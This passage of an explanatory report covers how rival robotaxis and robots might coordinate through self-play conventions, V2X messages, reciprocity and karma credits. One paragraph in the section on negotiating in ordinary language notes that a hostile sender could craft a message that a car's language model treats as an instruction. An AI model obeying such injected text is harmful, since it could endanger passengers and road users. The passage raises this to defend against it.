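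Copies of the finished policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, or about 17.5 years of continuous driving. For this test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances in the simulator and set every car to prioritise safety. Because the figure comes from careful copies driving among themselves in a simulator, it does not estimate how often a robotaxi would crash.

During training, each copy has its own randomly chosen weights for the parts of the reward, so some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. A car observes its neighbours' positions and speeds, but not their weights or destinations. The policy therefore has to handle drivers whose intentions are unknown, which is a reasonable approximation of meeting strangers.

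But all of Gigaflow's road users have the same neural network. *SHRED* (2026) points out that they also share one model of vehicle movement and one way of generating destinations, and *TerraZero* (2026) adds that all the maps were synthetic. A collision counts for much more in a cautious copy's reward than in a reckless one's, but the copies learned to drive together, so they may well share a habit about which of two cars should back out of a gap.

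### Meeting a policy trained elsewhere

Self-play became famous through chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a strategy that secures a certain result against the best opponent secures at least that result against any other, including a stranger. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play come from games like these, and that driving probably isn't one. Two cars at a gap can both lose, and a skilful policy can fail because the other car's policy learned a different convention.

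Suppose company A's convention is that the nearer car goes first, and company B's is that the farther car does. Each convention works perfectly within its own fleet. But when a car from A meets a car from B, both go if A's car is nearer, and both wait if B's is. With the delays from the earlier narrow-street example, each car loses 80 seconds on average, more than twice as much as if both had chosen at random.

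Research on other games suggests that such clashes happen. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving hints, on the negotiation game Diplomacy, and on simplified traffic games. In all of these, self-play can produce conventions that copies of the same system share but that work poorly with human partners.

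Their own experiments tested driving policies among copies of themselves and then among replayed recordings of human drivers. A policy trained purely by self-play collided in 1.0% of cases with copies and 2.7% with recordings. The comparison is slightly unfair to the policy, since a recorded car cannot brake and may hit it from behind. But with recordings it was at fault in 2.1% of cases, which is most of the 2.7%.

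Cornelisse and colleagues then penalised the policy during self-play for straying too far from 30 minutes of human driving in an existing Waymo dataset. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, and collisions between copies of the policy fell from 1.0% to 0.2%. This might also help rival companies, because if both keep their policies close to human driving in the same city, the policies should end up closer to each other, even though neither company has seen the other's software. It would probably work best for merging and turning, where human habits are visible in how cars move. It would help least on narrow streets, where people often wave to settle who goes first, because recordings of car positions don't include gestures.

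A policy can also learn a convention that contradicts the traffic code. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. They staged 63 encounters between two cars running copies of the same policy, one on a main road and one on a side road with a yield or stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the one on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. If a car running this policy met one that followed the traffic code, both might wait or both might go at once.

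The Tartu policy got into standoffs with unfamiliar traffic. In CARLA, a simulator with its own rule-based cars, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and neither cleared the road. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on others to cooperate. Gigaflow's policy had far fewer failures in CARLA, but its developers attribute a third of them to gridlocks caused by CARLA's own cars. The Tartu network is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so a larger one might drive much better. But more practice with copies of itself would not bring its conventions closer to those of another company's cars.

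None of these experiments paired policies from two companies. Recorded traffic doesn't react, and CARLA's cars follow fixed rules, so a rival's learned policy could be easier or harder to cooperate with. A company could record how a rival's cars behave on the road and add imitations of them to its self-play, though it would have to repeat this whenever the rival updated its software. *TerraZero* describes a method called SPACeR, which uses a central reference model to keep self-play from drifting into habits of its own. Competitors could in principle agree to use the same published model.

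### Ways to break a tie

A road rule is the easiest way to break a tie because it is set before the cars meet. "Pass on the right" would prevent most reciprocal dances, in which both cars keep moving to the same side. "The car closer to a passing place backs up" would determine which car does more of the manoeuvring on a narrow street. Both cars must be able to observe whatever the rule depends on. If their distances to a passing place are nearly equal, the rule could fall back on something that never ties, such as which number plate comes first alphabetically, provided that both cars can read the plates.

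Where no rule applies, a car can show what it is going to do by how it moves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their policy turned left across traffic if an oncoming car yielded and otherwise waited, although nobody had defined yielding as a signal. The movement has to be large enough to distinguish from sensor error. Stopping well before the gap and pulling over to the kerb is hard to misread, but if a car reverses a little at a time, as the Zoox reportedly did in Austin, the other car's software has to predict whether it will make more room.

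Two stopped cars can also wait for random times before moving. Suppose each picks a delay between 0 and 10 seconds and needs half a second to detect that the other has started. The first car then moves after 3.3 seconds on average, and in about 10% of cases both start before either detects the other. They then stop and draw new delays. This would separate two cars with identical software, as long as their random numbers differ.

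Random delay is less reliable between rivals, because a company can choose delays that favour its own cars. If the car that starts first goes through, cars that wait a random 0 to 5 seconds will go first in 75% of meetings with cars that wait a random 0 to 10. If the car that starts first has to back up, a company gains by choosing longer delays. Both companies would have to use the same range of delays, and a regulator or an industry body would probably have to check that they did.

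When everything else fails, the operator can bring in remote staff, who look through the car's cameras and suggest a way out. A person can recognise an unusual situation that the software has misread, such as a car facing the wrong way. But staff cost money, and the street stays blocked until somebody responds. Each company's staff control only that company's cars. Unless the two companies' staff can contact each other, both may order their cars to reverse, or both may wait for the other to act.

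## Messages, agreements and shared sensing

When two robotaxis are stuck nose to nose, a radio message could settle which one reverses. V2X, short for "vehicle to everything", covers radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or other road users. Radio can work around corners, unlike cameras and lasers, and a message can include things that no sensor measures, such as the exit a car is about to take.

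The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216, 2025) by SAE International, a professional body that publishes vehicle standards. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), part of an EU-funded online glossary, lists the 2021 edition's four classes, A to D, in order of how much cooperation they involve. SAE uses "cooperation" so broadly that a car that broadcasts its position is in class A even if it gives nothing up and helps nobody.

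### One merge, four kinds of message

Suppose a Waymo is driving in a motorway lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 120 metres from the point where a ramp joins. A Zoox on the ramp is 102 metres from the same point and will average 17 m/s. Both will arrive in 6 seconds, but they need to be 2 seconds apart, so one has to take 8 seconds. A wall hides each car from the other until about 2 seconds before they arrive.

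In class A, status-sharing, the Zoox broadcasts its position and speed. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) sums up this class as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The Waymo can work out that the two cars would arrive together, so it can slow down immediately and average 15 m/s instead of braking hard at the end of the wall. It may assume that the Zoox is on the ramp, but not that the Zoox will keep its speed. If a message is lost, the next one replaces it a fraction of a second later, but if all of them are lost, the Waymo must rely on its own sensors alone.

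In class B, intent-sharing, the Zoox adds that it plans to enter the lane in 6 seconds. This helps the Waymo predict the merge, but the Waymo isn't required to make room. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) specifies that receivers don't have to act on a plan, and that every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do. In its example, one car announces a lane change and another slows to keep its distance. The Zoox can't tell whether the Waymo received the message, so it can't treat its announcement as permission to enter.

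Class C, agreement-seeking, lets the Zoox propose that it enter first and the Waymo arrive two seconds later. The Waymo can accept, refuse or suggest something else. If a lorry that the Zoox cannot detect from behind the wall is close behind the Waymo, slowing down may be dangerous, and the Waymo can propose that the Zoox wait until both have passed.

Lost messages cause more trouble here. If the Zoox's proposal is lost, the Zoox gets no answer and should treat the silence as a refusal. But if the Waymo's acceptance is lost, the Waymo slows to arrive after 8 seconds. The Zoox, having received no answer, may do the same, which would put them back on course to meet.

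The Zoox could confirm that it received the acceptance, but that confirmation might also be lost. Computer scientists have proved that if any message can be lost, no fixed number of messages makes both parties certain that they have agreed. Sending copies reduces the risk. If each message has an independent 5% chance of being lost, all three copies fail only once in 8,000 attempts, though behind a wall they would probably be lost together. The Zoox should therefore enter only once its own sensors confirm the gap. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) also allows for failed agreements, since vehicles may depart from an agreed plan and must still drive competently when others depart from it.

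In class D, prescriptive cooperation, a roadside controller might order the Waymo to slow and the Zoox to enter. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) outlines a merge of this type, in which the vehicles support the controller with class A or class C messages. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), there must be an earlier understanding that the vehicles will obey, but they don't have to be willing at the time. A transport authority may direct any relevant road user, and a fleet's operations centre may direct its own vehicles, but a Zoox has no authority to direct a Waymo.

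In class D, the worst kind of message loss is when only one of two orders arrives. If "enter" reaches the Zoox but "slow" never reaches the Waymo, the Zoox may enter a lane where the Waymo hasn't made room. A well-designed controller would wait for the Waymo to acknowledge "slow" before sending "enter" to the Zoox.

### The European message formats

The classes describe what a message is for, and separate standards fix its format. In Europe, the standards institute ETSI sets these formats. Its Cooperative Awareness Message, which is class A, contains the sender's position, speed and heading. A car sends this message between one and ten times a second, and sends the next one sooner if it has moved more than 4 metres, which means about five times a second at 20 m/s. ETSI's Collective Perception Message, also class A, lists objects that the sender has detected, such as a cyclist hidden from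 the receiver.

ETSI's Manoeuvre Coordination Message is for planned and requested movements. It can serve class B when a car only announces its plan, class C when cars negotiate, and potentially class D when roadside equipment gives instructions.

The receiver still has to work out what the messages mean together. In Loke's example, a car learns that two vehicles are driving towards each other and that a third is standing in their path. Nobody has sent a warning about a three-vehicle crash, so the car has to predict the crash itself and choose how to avoid it. Similarly, when an ambulance approaches, all the nearby cars receive the same message, but each has to find its own move so that together they clear a path.

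### How much sharing helps

Sharing information about parking spaces doesn't always save time. In one study that Loke reviews, cars in a car park received a list of free spaces at the gate, told each other where they intended to park and negotiated when their choices conflicted. This cut the time to park by up to 25%. But in another study's simulation, cars only passed on information about spaces, and searches became barely shorter and occasionally longer. If five cars are told of one free space and all drive to it, four have wasted the trip. A third group of researchers tried to reduce this competition by having each car tell others only about spaces it didn't intend to use.

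Loke reports that vehicles reached their destinations up to 30% sooner when they coordinated their routes with others they happened to meet at junctions, without a city-wide agreement. However, they were compared with vehicles that all took the shortest route. Navigation software already steers drivers around congestion, so robotaxis would probably gain less.

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested shared sensing in simulation in *CoopReflect*. Language models drove cars that had to overtake, turn left or deal with a red light while some of the traffic was out of sight. Other vehicles could describe what they had detected. The table gives success rates for one learning method, in which the models stored corrections to their earlier mistakes.

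| Task | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 4% | 90% |
| Red light | 7% | 67% |
| Left turn | 36% | 39% |

A separate system that exchanged processed laser-scanner data but no language succeeded in about 81% of the left-turn and red-light runs and just over 90% of the overtaking runs. Cui and colleagues chose accident-prone situations where a message was likely to help, so the gain on an ordinary trip would be far smaller.

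Some of the helpers in these tasks, such as a stationary truck, had no destination and earned no reward of their own. They had an incentive to send messages only because the researchers set all the vehicles to maximise their joint reward. A competitor's truck would have no such incentive unless its owner supplied one.

### Why a fleet may keep its data

Suppose each of four fleets passes a random 30% of a city's streets in any five minutes. One fleet alone has fresh data on 30% of the streets, three that pool their data have 66%, and all four have 76%. If the fourth fleet reads the pool without uploading anything, it still has 76%, but its rivals drop to 66%. Each fleet therefore does better by free-riding, like the two delivery companies in the earlier example.

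The remedy is again to admit only contributors. This works for a map on a server, but not well for a hazard warning sent by radio, which any receiver in range can pick up. Senders could encrypt the warning so that only contributors could read it, but that would put passengers and pedestrians at risk because an operator hadn't joined.

The pool could also pay fleets, in money or credits. If it pays for every upload, fleets will upload data from the same street repeatedly. If it pays only for new coverage, a fleet's payment depends on when it joins, because the first fleet adds 30 percentage points and the fourth only 10. Economists often solve this with the Shapley value, which is the average of what a participant adds across all possible orders of joining. Here, every fleet would be paid for 19 points.

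A legal duty seems more suitable than a reward for warnings, because sending a warning takes very little effort and silence can cause serious harm. A 2013 EU regulation already requires road operators and traffic-information services to share data they hold on hazards such as slippery roads, obstacles and wrong-way drivers. A robotaxi company that offers no information service would probably fall outside it. A city could write a similar duty into the certification that Loke proposes for robots in public space. The city would also have to specify how quickly and how precisely companies must report, or a company could comply by sending warnings too late to be useful.

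### Whom to believe

A car that treats every message as true is easy to manipulate. Somebody with a radio could falsely report a broken-down lorry to clear a lane. The signatures and certificates described earlier prevent the simplest attacks of this kind.

If a car signed five messages a second with the same permanent certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track its passengers' journeys. V2X systems therefore give each vehicle a set of short-lived certificates, or pseudonyms, to switch between. But then a Zoox that received a false warning yesterday can't tell from the certificate whether today's message comes from the same car. An attacker could also use several of one car's pseudonyms at once to make it look like a queue of traffic.

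Receivers can catch some false messages with plausibility checks. Two messages sent 0.2 seconds apart by a car travelling at 17 m/s should give positions about 3.4 metres apart. If the positions are 30 metres apart, at least one is wrong. Receivers can also compare messages with their own sensor data. When the Zoox emerges from behind the wall, the Waymo's sensors should detect it where the Zoox's messages placed it. If a message reported a queue that doesn't exist, the sensors would show empty road.

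These checks are weakest for hazards that a car's own sensors can't detect, which is where V2X is most useful. The car can ease off after an unconfirmed warning and brake hard only once it has better evidence. A second report helps, particularly if it comes from another company's vehicle. Two Waymos may make the same mistake about a shadow on the road because they run the same software, but a Waymo and a Zoox are less likely to.

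A vehicle that detects a false message can report it by sending the signed message and its own measurements to an authority, which can link the sender's pseudonyms and revoke its certificates. The authority has to treat reports with caution, because the reporter's own sensors may be faulty, or a company might report a competitor without good reason. An investigation also takes far longer than a merge, so reports protect other cars later but not the one that received the false message.

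### A genuine signature on a false promise

Signatures stop an outsider from posing as a Waymo, but a real Waymo could still promise to make room and then close the gap. Its certificate would be valid, its message intact and its stated position correct, and the receiver couldn't use its sensors to check the promise until the Waymo was due to keep it.

Even then, a single broken agreement is weak evidence of dishonesty. The Waymo may have closed the gap to avoid being hit from behind, and the J3216 definition of an agreement permits vehicles to change their plans. A longer record is stronger evidence. Suppose honest cars have to break 5% of their agreements, and one company's cars break 12 out of 40. We would expect an honest fleet to break two, and the chance of it breaking 12 or more is below one in a million if the cases are independent. They might not be, since a week of roadworks at one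 ramp could account for most of the broken agreements.

Pseudonyms make it hard to keep a record of broken promises, because they hide which ones came from the same sender. Certificates could name the company without identifying the car, which would protect passengers' privacy reasonably well in a fleet of a thousand vehicles but poorly in a fleet of three.

A company's incentive to lie depends on the game. If two cars only need to avoid turning at the same moment, and the order doesn't matter to either company, a false message hurts its sender too. In Chicken, a car gains by falsely reporting that it can't reverse, if the other car acts on the report. On the narrow street described earlier, the lie would save 20 seconds each time. This is another reason to base the rule on facts that both cars can check, and to ignore claims about urgency.

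### Negotiating in ordinary language

Fixed message formats let cars communicate only about situations that the formats' designers anticipated. Cars with language models can instead negotiate in English. *LangCoop* (2025) argues that language would work between vehicles with different sensors and underlying models, and would let human drivers take part. Rival fleets would benefit from this flexibility if their cars could interpret each other's messages.

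Cui and colleagues tested negotiation during overtaking, merging onto a motorway and leaving one. Each car received a written description of the traffic within its line of sight, so there were no sensor errors. Every half second of simulated time, the car chose a driving command, such as "slow down", and could send a message.

The researchers' main method was a debriefing after runs that failed because of poor cooperation. One car's model proposed a joint strategy, and the others took turns commenting on it. Each model then wrote itself a summary, which became part of its instructions for later runs. The table compares debriefed models with untrained models and with models that reviewed their mistakes alone. Each figure is the average share of cars that reached their target in time without a collision.

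| Method | Overtaking | Merging | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, silent | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Untrained, with messages | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| Reviewed alone, silent | 37% | 84% | 67% |
| Reviewed alone, with messages | 43% | 80% | 46% |
| Debriefed together, with messages | 96% | 93% | 81% |

Messages alone helped untrained cars to merge, but made them worse at leaving the motorway. Debriefed cars did best in every task, though their results for leaving the motorway varied widely between repetitions. Cui and colleagues never tested debriefed cars without messages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from messages on the road and how much from settling on a strategy beforehand. The cars also came to rely on short words such as "hold" and "go", which a standard message could convey just as well.

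The large model took about 10 seconds to make each decision, and the simulator was paused during that time. A real car at 20 m/s would travel 200 metres in 10 seconds and be well past the ramp. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to imitate the debriefed cars. It took 0.14 to 0.20 seconds per decision in the negotiation tasks, in which time a car at the same speed would travel 3 to 4 metres. Those times don't fully account for radio delays. In a separate test, the smaller model succeeded in 89% of overtaking runs, 100% of merges and 97% of exits.

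All of these cars maximised a joint reward, so none were rivals, and the debriefed ones had practised together. The untrained cars, which are closer to two companies' robotaxis meeting for the first time, did badly. But they ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models might cooperate much better without practice. A useful next test would pair models trained separately by different teams and reward each car for its own progress.

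Ordinary language also makes more kinds of deception possible. A receiving car can compare a stated speed with its radar readings, but it can't easily check a claim that another car's passenger is on the way to hospital. A hostile sender might write a message that the receiver's language model treats as an instruction. Developers could let the model interpret messages while separate software determines which movements are safe.

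### Whether rivals exchange messages today

凤凰网 gave no source for its claim that the robotaxis in the Austin standoff could not communicate with other brands' vehicles. The claim is plausible, but the standoff doesn't prove it, because cars that share their positions may still have no agreed way to decide which one reverses.

Waymo's description of its technology is compatible with the claim but doesn't confirm it. Its cars communicate with operations centres over encrypted connections, but don't need a constant wireless connection to operate safely. Waymo also isolates steering, braking and the computers that determine the car's movements from outside communication. A car with this design could still receive a rival's message as advice, as long as the message couldn't control the car directly. Waymo's design isn't evidence about Zoox, Tesla or delivery robot companies.

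Tesla's clips of its robotaxis stopping for Waymo and Avride cars, which Infobae described, don't show whether the cars exchanged messages, because a car can brake for another using cameras alone. Loke wrote in 2021 that two companies were testing robotaxi fleets in the same area, and that such taxis might be coordinated centrally without exchanging messages directly. Central coordination within each fleet would not coordinate taxis from different fleets when they meet.

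In an older filing on the 5.9 GHz radio band, published by the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, the US government described V2X as valuable for safety and performance but not required for deploying automated vehicles. It expected more advanced uses, such as vehicles driving in close convoy, to need the whole band. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission decided to open 45 of the band's 75 MHz to Wi-Fi and similar uses.

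If rival companies' robotaxis don't exchange messages, the reasons are probably practical. Robotaxis share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who send no messages, so developers must solve most of the driving problem without radio anyway. A radio is also of little use to its owner until competitors fit compatible ones. Accepting messages from outside gives attackers a possible way in, and could lead to disputes over who pays if a false message contributes to a crash.

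Even an awareness message, the simplest type, might have helped in Austin. These messages can include whether the sender is driving forwards or in reverse, so one could have corrected the error if the Waymo's software mistook the front of the Zoox for its back. If both cars had registered the scene correctly and neither would give way, they would have needed a class C agreement and a rule for what happens when each proposes that the other reverse.

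## Repaying a favour

A robotaxi that lets a rival company's car merge loses a few seconds. Its owner can get that time back if the rival's cars later let its cars merge. Giving way may then be the owner's best choice, even if its software puts no weight on the rival's time.

### Two fleets that keep meeting

Direct reciprocity means returning help or harm to the party it came from, so it depends on the same parties meeting repeatedly. Two particular robotaxis may never meet again, but their fleets may meet hundreds of times a day. Because the cars in each fleet share software and records, one Zoox can repay a favour that a Waymo did for another Zoox.

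Suppose that in each meeting the merging car saves b seconds, the car that yields loses c, and each company's car is the one merging half the time. If both fleets yield, each company gains (b − c)/2 seconds per meeting on average. Now suppose that one company refuses once and the other never yields to it again. Refusing saves c seconds immediately but forfeits the average gain in every later meeting. If δ is the probability that another meeting follows each one, giving way is worthwhile when

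c ≤ (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) × (b − c)/2 = δ/(1 − δ) × (b − c)/2.

In the earlier merging example, b was 6 and c was 2, so δ has to be at least 1/2. For two individual cars with a 1% chance of meeting again, the expected future benefit is about 0.02 seconds, far less than the 2 seconds saved by refusing. For two fleets with a 99.9% chance of meeting again, it is 1,998 seconds.

A company would probably take longer than one meeting to notice a refusal. Suppose the fleets meet 200 times a day and each company reviews its records weekly. A company that stops yielding gains an extra second per meeting on average, or 1,400 seconds by the first review. If the other company then stops yielding for a week, the first loses 2 seconds per meeting, or 2,800 in total. A company that cheats therefore loses time overall if the response lasts more than half a week. The company that responds also loses 2,800 seconds,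 though, so its managers may be tempted to overlook the offence. A company that plans to leave the city next week would also lose little from a response.

The folk theorem, a general result in game theory, is that players who meet repeatedly and value the future enough can sustain roughly the same range of outcomes as programs that read each other's code. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) point out in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* that the classic proofs require players to detect that somebody broke the arrangement and to identify who it was.

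Detection is harder when cooperative cars sometimes fail to yield, perhaps because a cyclist is in the way. If each fleet answered every refusal with another, one such failure could set off a long run of refusals. A fleet can avoid this by judging a rival on a longer record, as with broken agreements, and responding only when refusals exceed a set rate. But a rival that knew the rate, say 15 in every 100 meetings, could refuse that often without consequence.

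### When somebody else repays

In indirect reciprocity, third parties repay a favour based on a record. If an Avride car lets a Waymo car in, a Zoox car that can read the record may later let an Avride car in. This suits small companies, whose cars may rarely meet those of any one rival.

The record has to reach enough cars. Suppose most cars yield to any car that they don't know to be a refuser, and a share q of them know each car's record. Over two meetings, one in each role, a car that yields gains 6 seconds and loses 2, a net gain of 4. A car that never yields loses nothing and gains 6(1 − q) seconds on average. Yielding is better when 4 is greater than 6(1 − q), so q must be above 1/3.

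Elokda and colleagues describe a version of the folk theorem for strangers who meet at random. Each player has a public status, which turns bad if it breaks the arrangement, and later partners punish players with a bad status. On the road, the record would have to distinguish a Zoox that refuses to cooperate with a car because of its bad status from one that refuses everybody. Otherwise, a vehicle that punished another would get a bad status itself.

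A status also can't show whether a refusal was justified. If companies excuse a car that refuses because its passenger is about to miss a flight, they may start claiming that every trip is urgent, since rivals can't check.

### Taking turns in a driving game

Two people who meet repeatedly can share a burden by taking turns. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how driver assistance affects this turn-taking. They recruited 300 people online in the United States and put them in pairs. Each person drove a robot car about 6.5 cm long over the internet, watching through its camera. Each pair's cars approached each other on a single-lane model road.

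Each pair played ten rounds of a game of Chicken. A player's bonus began at $1.50 and shrank until their car reached the far end, and anyone who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got nothing for that round. Driving off the road to make way cut a car's speed by 75%.

In the main experiment, 240 people drove in pairs under one of four conditions: manual control, automatic braking, automatic steering, or both. Automatic braking stopped a car once when it got close to the other car. Automatic steering made the cars swerve in opposite directions at the last moment. Half of the pairs in each condition could send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" while driving. Each combination of condition and messaging had 15 pairs, so small differences may be due to chance. The table shows the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence.

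| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Among pairs without messages, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds under manual control. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6%, probably because the slower approach gave players more time to decide. Automatic steering cut it to 4.7%. Most players with automatic steering drove straight at each other, since both cars would swerve anyway.

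Shirado and colleagues say that automatic steering turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single round isn't quite one, because two drivers who both swerve by hand do no better than two whose cars swerve automatically. Taking turns could still pay more over several rounds, but in practice players with automatic steering earned more than even the pairs who successfully took turns, so the loss of reciprocity didn't reduce their earnings. The condition with both systems is more worrying, because the automatic swerve was slower there and players rarely took turns, even though doing so would have paid best.

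The other 60 people had automatic steering for only half of the game. Those who gained it after five rounds quickly stopped giving way. Those who lost it mostly kept driving as they had before, although driving straight on could now cause a crash.

People chose when to give way throughout the experiment, so it doesn't show what two autonomous machines would do. Payoffs should still matter, because developers have less reason to program a car to yield if a safety system means it loses little by refusing. But on a street lined with parked cars there is nowhere to swerve, and two cars that both press on will still block each other. Selfish driving may not persist as it did in the experiment, since a company can replace its software overnight. Two fleets could also take turns from their first day by following the rule "whoever gave way last time goes first", provided their records agree.

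Such a rule ignores how much each car needs to go first. A taxi taking someone to the airport might have to let an empty car go first just because it's the empty car's turn.

### How karma credits work

Karma credits let cars take turns while allowing for urgency. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, proposed them for right of way at junctions, where two cars seldom meet again and so have little reason to yield. A file-sharing system from 2003 had already used credits called karma to discourage people from downloading without contributing. The process for cars is as follows:

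1. Each car starts with some credits, for example 9.
2. When two cars want the same space, each makes a sealed bid of no more than its balance.
3. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid. A coin toss settles ties.
4. The payment goes to the car that gave way, or into a pot that the system shares among all the accounts.
5. A cap limits how many credits one account can hold.

Nobody can buy credits, and the total stays the same. A car with no urgent trip has a reason to bid low, because losing leaves it with more credits relative to the winner. If an owner exaggerates the urgency of every trip, the car will run short of credits for the trips that really are urgent, so nobody needs to check whether a passenger is late for a flight.

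*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with three cars, which are given company names here. Suppose the winner of each meeting in the city puts 6 credits into a shared pot. Half of all cars win, so the pot returns 3 credits to each car after each of its meetings.

| Meeting | Bids | Waymo's balance | Zoox's balance | Tesla's balance |
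|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Waymo (urgent) meets Zoox | 6 and 2 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Zoox (urgent) meets Tesla | 6 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Tesla (urgent) meets Waymo | 6 and 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each car goes first once, when its trip is urgent, and gives way once, when it isn't, so all three end with the same number of credits they started with. If a delay counts as 5 on an urgent trip and 1 on any other, the three delays total 3. Tossing a coin at each meeting would give an average total of 9.

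Censi and colleagues calculated how selfish cars would bid and simulated 200 of them. When the cars gave future delays enough weight, the outcome was nearly as good as if a central controller had known every car's urgency. Cars that ignored future delays bid everything on each urgent trip and did much worse, though still better than with random priority.

In 2022 calculations by Elokda and colleagues, short-sighted participants did better when they shared payments through a pot than when they paid each other directly, because sharing kept them from running out of credits before an urgent trip. When participants ignored the future entirely and paid each other directly, all the credits ended up in one account. With far-sighted participants, the two methods performed about equally well.

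The 2024 paper tested credits on 400 people in groups of 20. Over 50 rounds, they bid against random, anonymous opponents for an unspecified resource, and their pay depended on winning it when they valued it most. About 90% did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped taking part. The median gain was only about 11–12%. Always giving the resource to the person with the more urgent need would have raised scores by a third in half of the groups and by a half in the rest. The participants' main mistake was bidding too much when their need was low. Fleets might do better because software could calculate their bids, but the experiment didn't test this.

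Outside experiments, American food banks bid for donated food with credits called shares, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the shares they spend. As with cars, the participants need the resource repeatedly, and charging money for it seems inappropriate. But a food bank has much longer to prepare a bid than a car approaching a junction.

### Credits in a simulated warehouse

Robots can also earn credits by taking a detour. Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues (2026), in *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding*, simulated warehouse robots that collected and delivered goods on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. When two planned routes conflicted, each robot calculated how many extra time steps a detour would take. The robots then compared

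extra steps + 0.5 × credit balance,

and the one with the lower score took the detour. It earned as many credits as its detour had extra steps, and the other robot lost the same number.

Suppose a detour would take robot A 2 extra steps and robot B 3, and neither has any credits. A takes the detour, which leaves A with 2 credits and B with −2. If the same conflict happens again, A's score is 2 + 1 = 3 and B's is 3 − 1 = 2, so B takes the detour. The two detours add 5 steps in total. If A had taken both, they would have added only 4, but A would have done all the extra travel.

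Riehl and colleagues compared the credits with three other methods. Token-passing, in which robots planned one at a time and had to avoid all routes already fixed, completed the fewest deliveries. In selfish negotiation, a robot agreed to another's request to change route only if it lost nothing by doing so. In altruistic negotiation, whichever robot had the shorter detour took it. Credits performed about as well on average as both kinds of negotiation, but with credits the time from pickup to delivery varied less from task to task. When the researchers gave credit balances a weight well above 0.5, deliveries became slower on average, because the robot with the longer detour took it more often.

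The simulation is weaker evidence about rivals, because all the robots followed the same rule and reported their detours honestly. A rival could exaggerate its detour, so that it would be less likely to have to take it and would earn more credits if it did. The researchers also reset a robot's balance whenever it picked up a new load, so the credits evened out burdens within a delivery, but a robot could not use them to repay a favour from an earlier one.

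### Paying with money

Money could repay a favour immediately, even between companies that never expect to meet again. Censi and colleagues review several proposals for auctions at junctions. In one, the cars at the front of each lane bid for the next time slot, which a junction manager sells. In another, cars further back can add to the bid of the car in front, since they also benefit if it moves. A third charges each car according to the delay it causes others. More elaborate auctions sell combinations of times and positions within the junction, but working out who has won can take too much computation.

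Cash auctions favour people who can afford to bid. A passenger in no hurry might pay $2 to save 20 seconds and go ahead of someone who is late for a hospital appointment but can spare only 50 cents. With credits, both cars start with the same balance, and the passenger in no hurry has good reason to save credits for another day. Bidding with money could also let a rich robotaxi company outbid a smaller rival at every junction just to slow the rival's service.

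Equal credits can be less efficient when some users have urgent trips more often than others. In 2022, Elokda and colleagues modelled a population in which most participants had an urgent need 10% of the time, but a tenth of the population had one 50% of the time. With credits, that tenth got priority in only 43.6% of their meetings, compared with 68% under a controller who knew everyone's needs. This limits what users can gain by exaggerating their urgency, but it could also delay vans taking patients to hospital. A city could give such vans extra credits, though it would then have to decide who deserves them.

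If companies could sell their credits, the wealthy would regain their advantage. Banning sales may not be enough, because one company could secretly pay another to make low bids whenever their cars meet.

Money seems more suitable for lorries that travel together in a platoon. Driving close together reduces air resistance and saves fuel, but the lorry in front typically saves the least. Suppose three lorries with different owners form a platoon in which the leader saves $2 and each follower saves $8. If each follower pays the leader $2, each owner gains $6. Two lorries alone would save $10, or $5 each if split equally, so no pair gains by leaving the third behind.

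Equal shares can fail when joining has its own cost. If the third lorry has to wait for the others, and the wait costs its owner $7, the total gain falls to $11, or about $3.67 each. The first two owners would do better on their own, with $5 each. They should still let the third join if they keep at least that much, which leaves the third owner at most $1. The owners could avoid payments by taking turns in front, but a lorry that leaves at the next exit may never take its turn.

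### Cooperating for part of the way

Machines heading for different destinations may gain from travelling together, even without payment. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, model two travellers on a network. Each link takes a certain time to cross, and some points cause a delay that is shorter if the travellers deal with it together. Two delivery robots might, for example, get through a heavy gate faster as a pair. Each traveller chooses its whole route in advance, including any waiting, and aims only to arrive as early as possible.

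In one example, a traveller waits for its partner and so sets off again at time 8 instead of 7. The pair then save time further on, and the traveller arrives at time 18. Without the wait, it would have arrived at 19.

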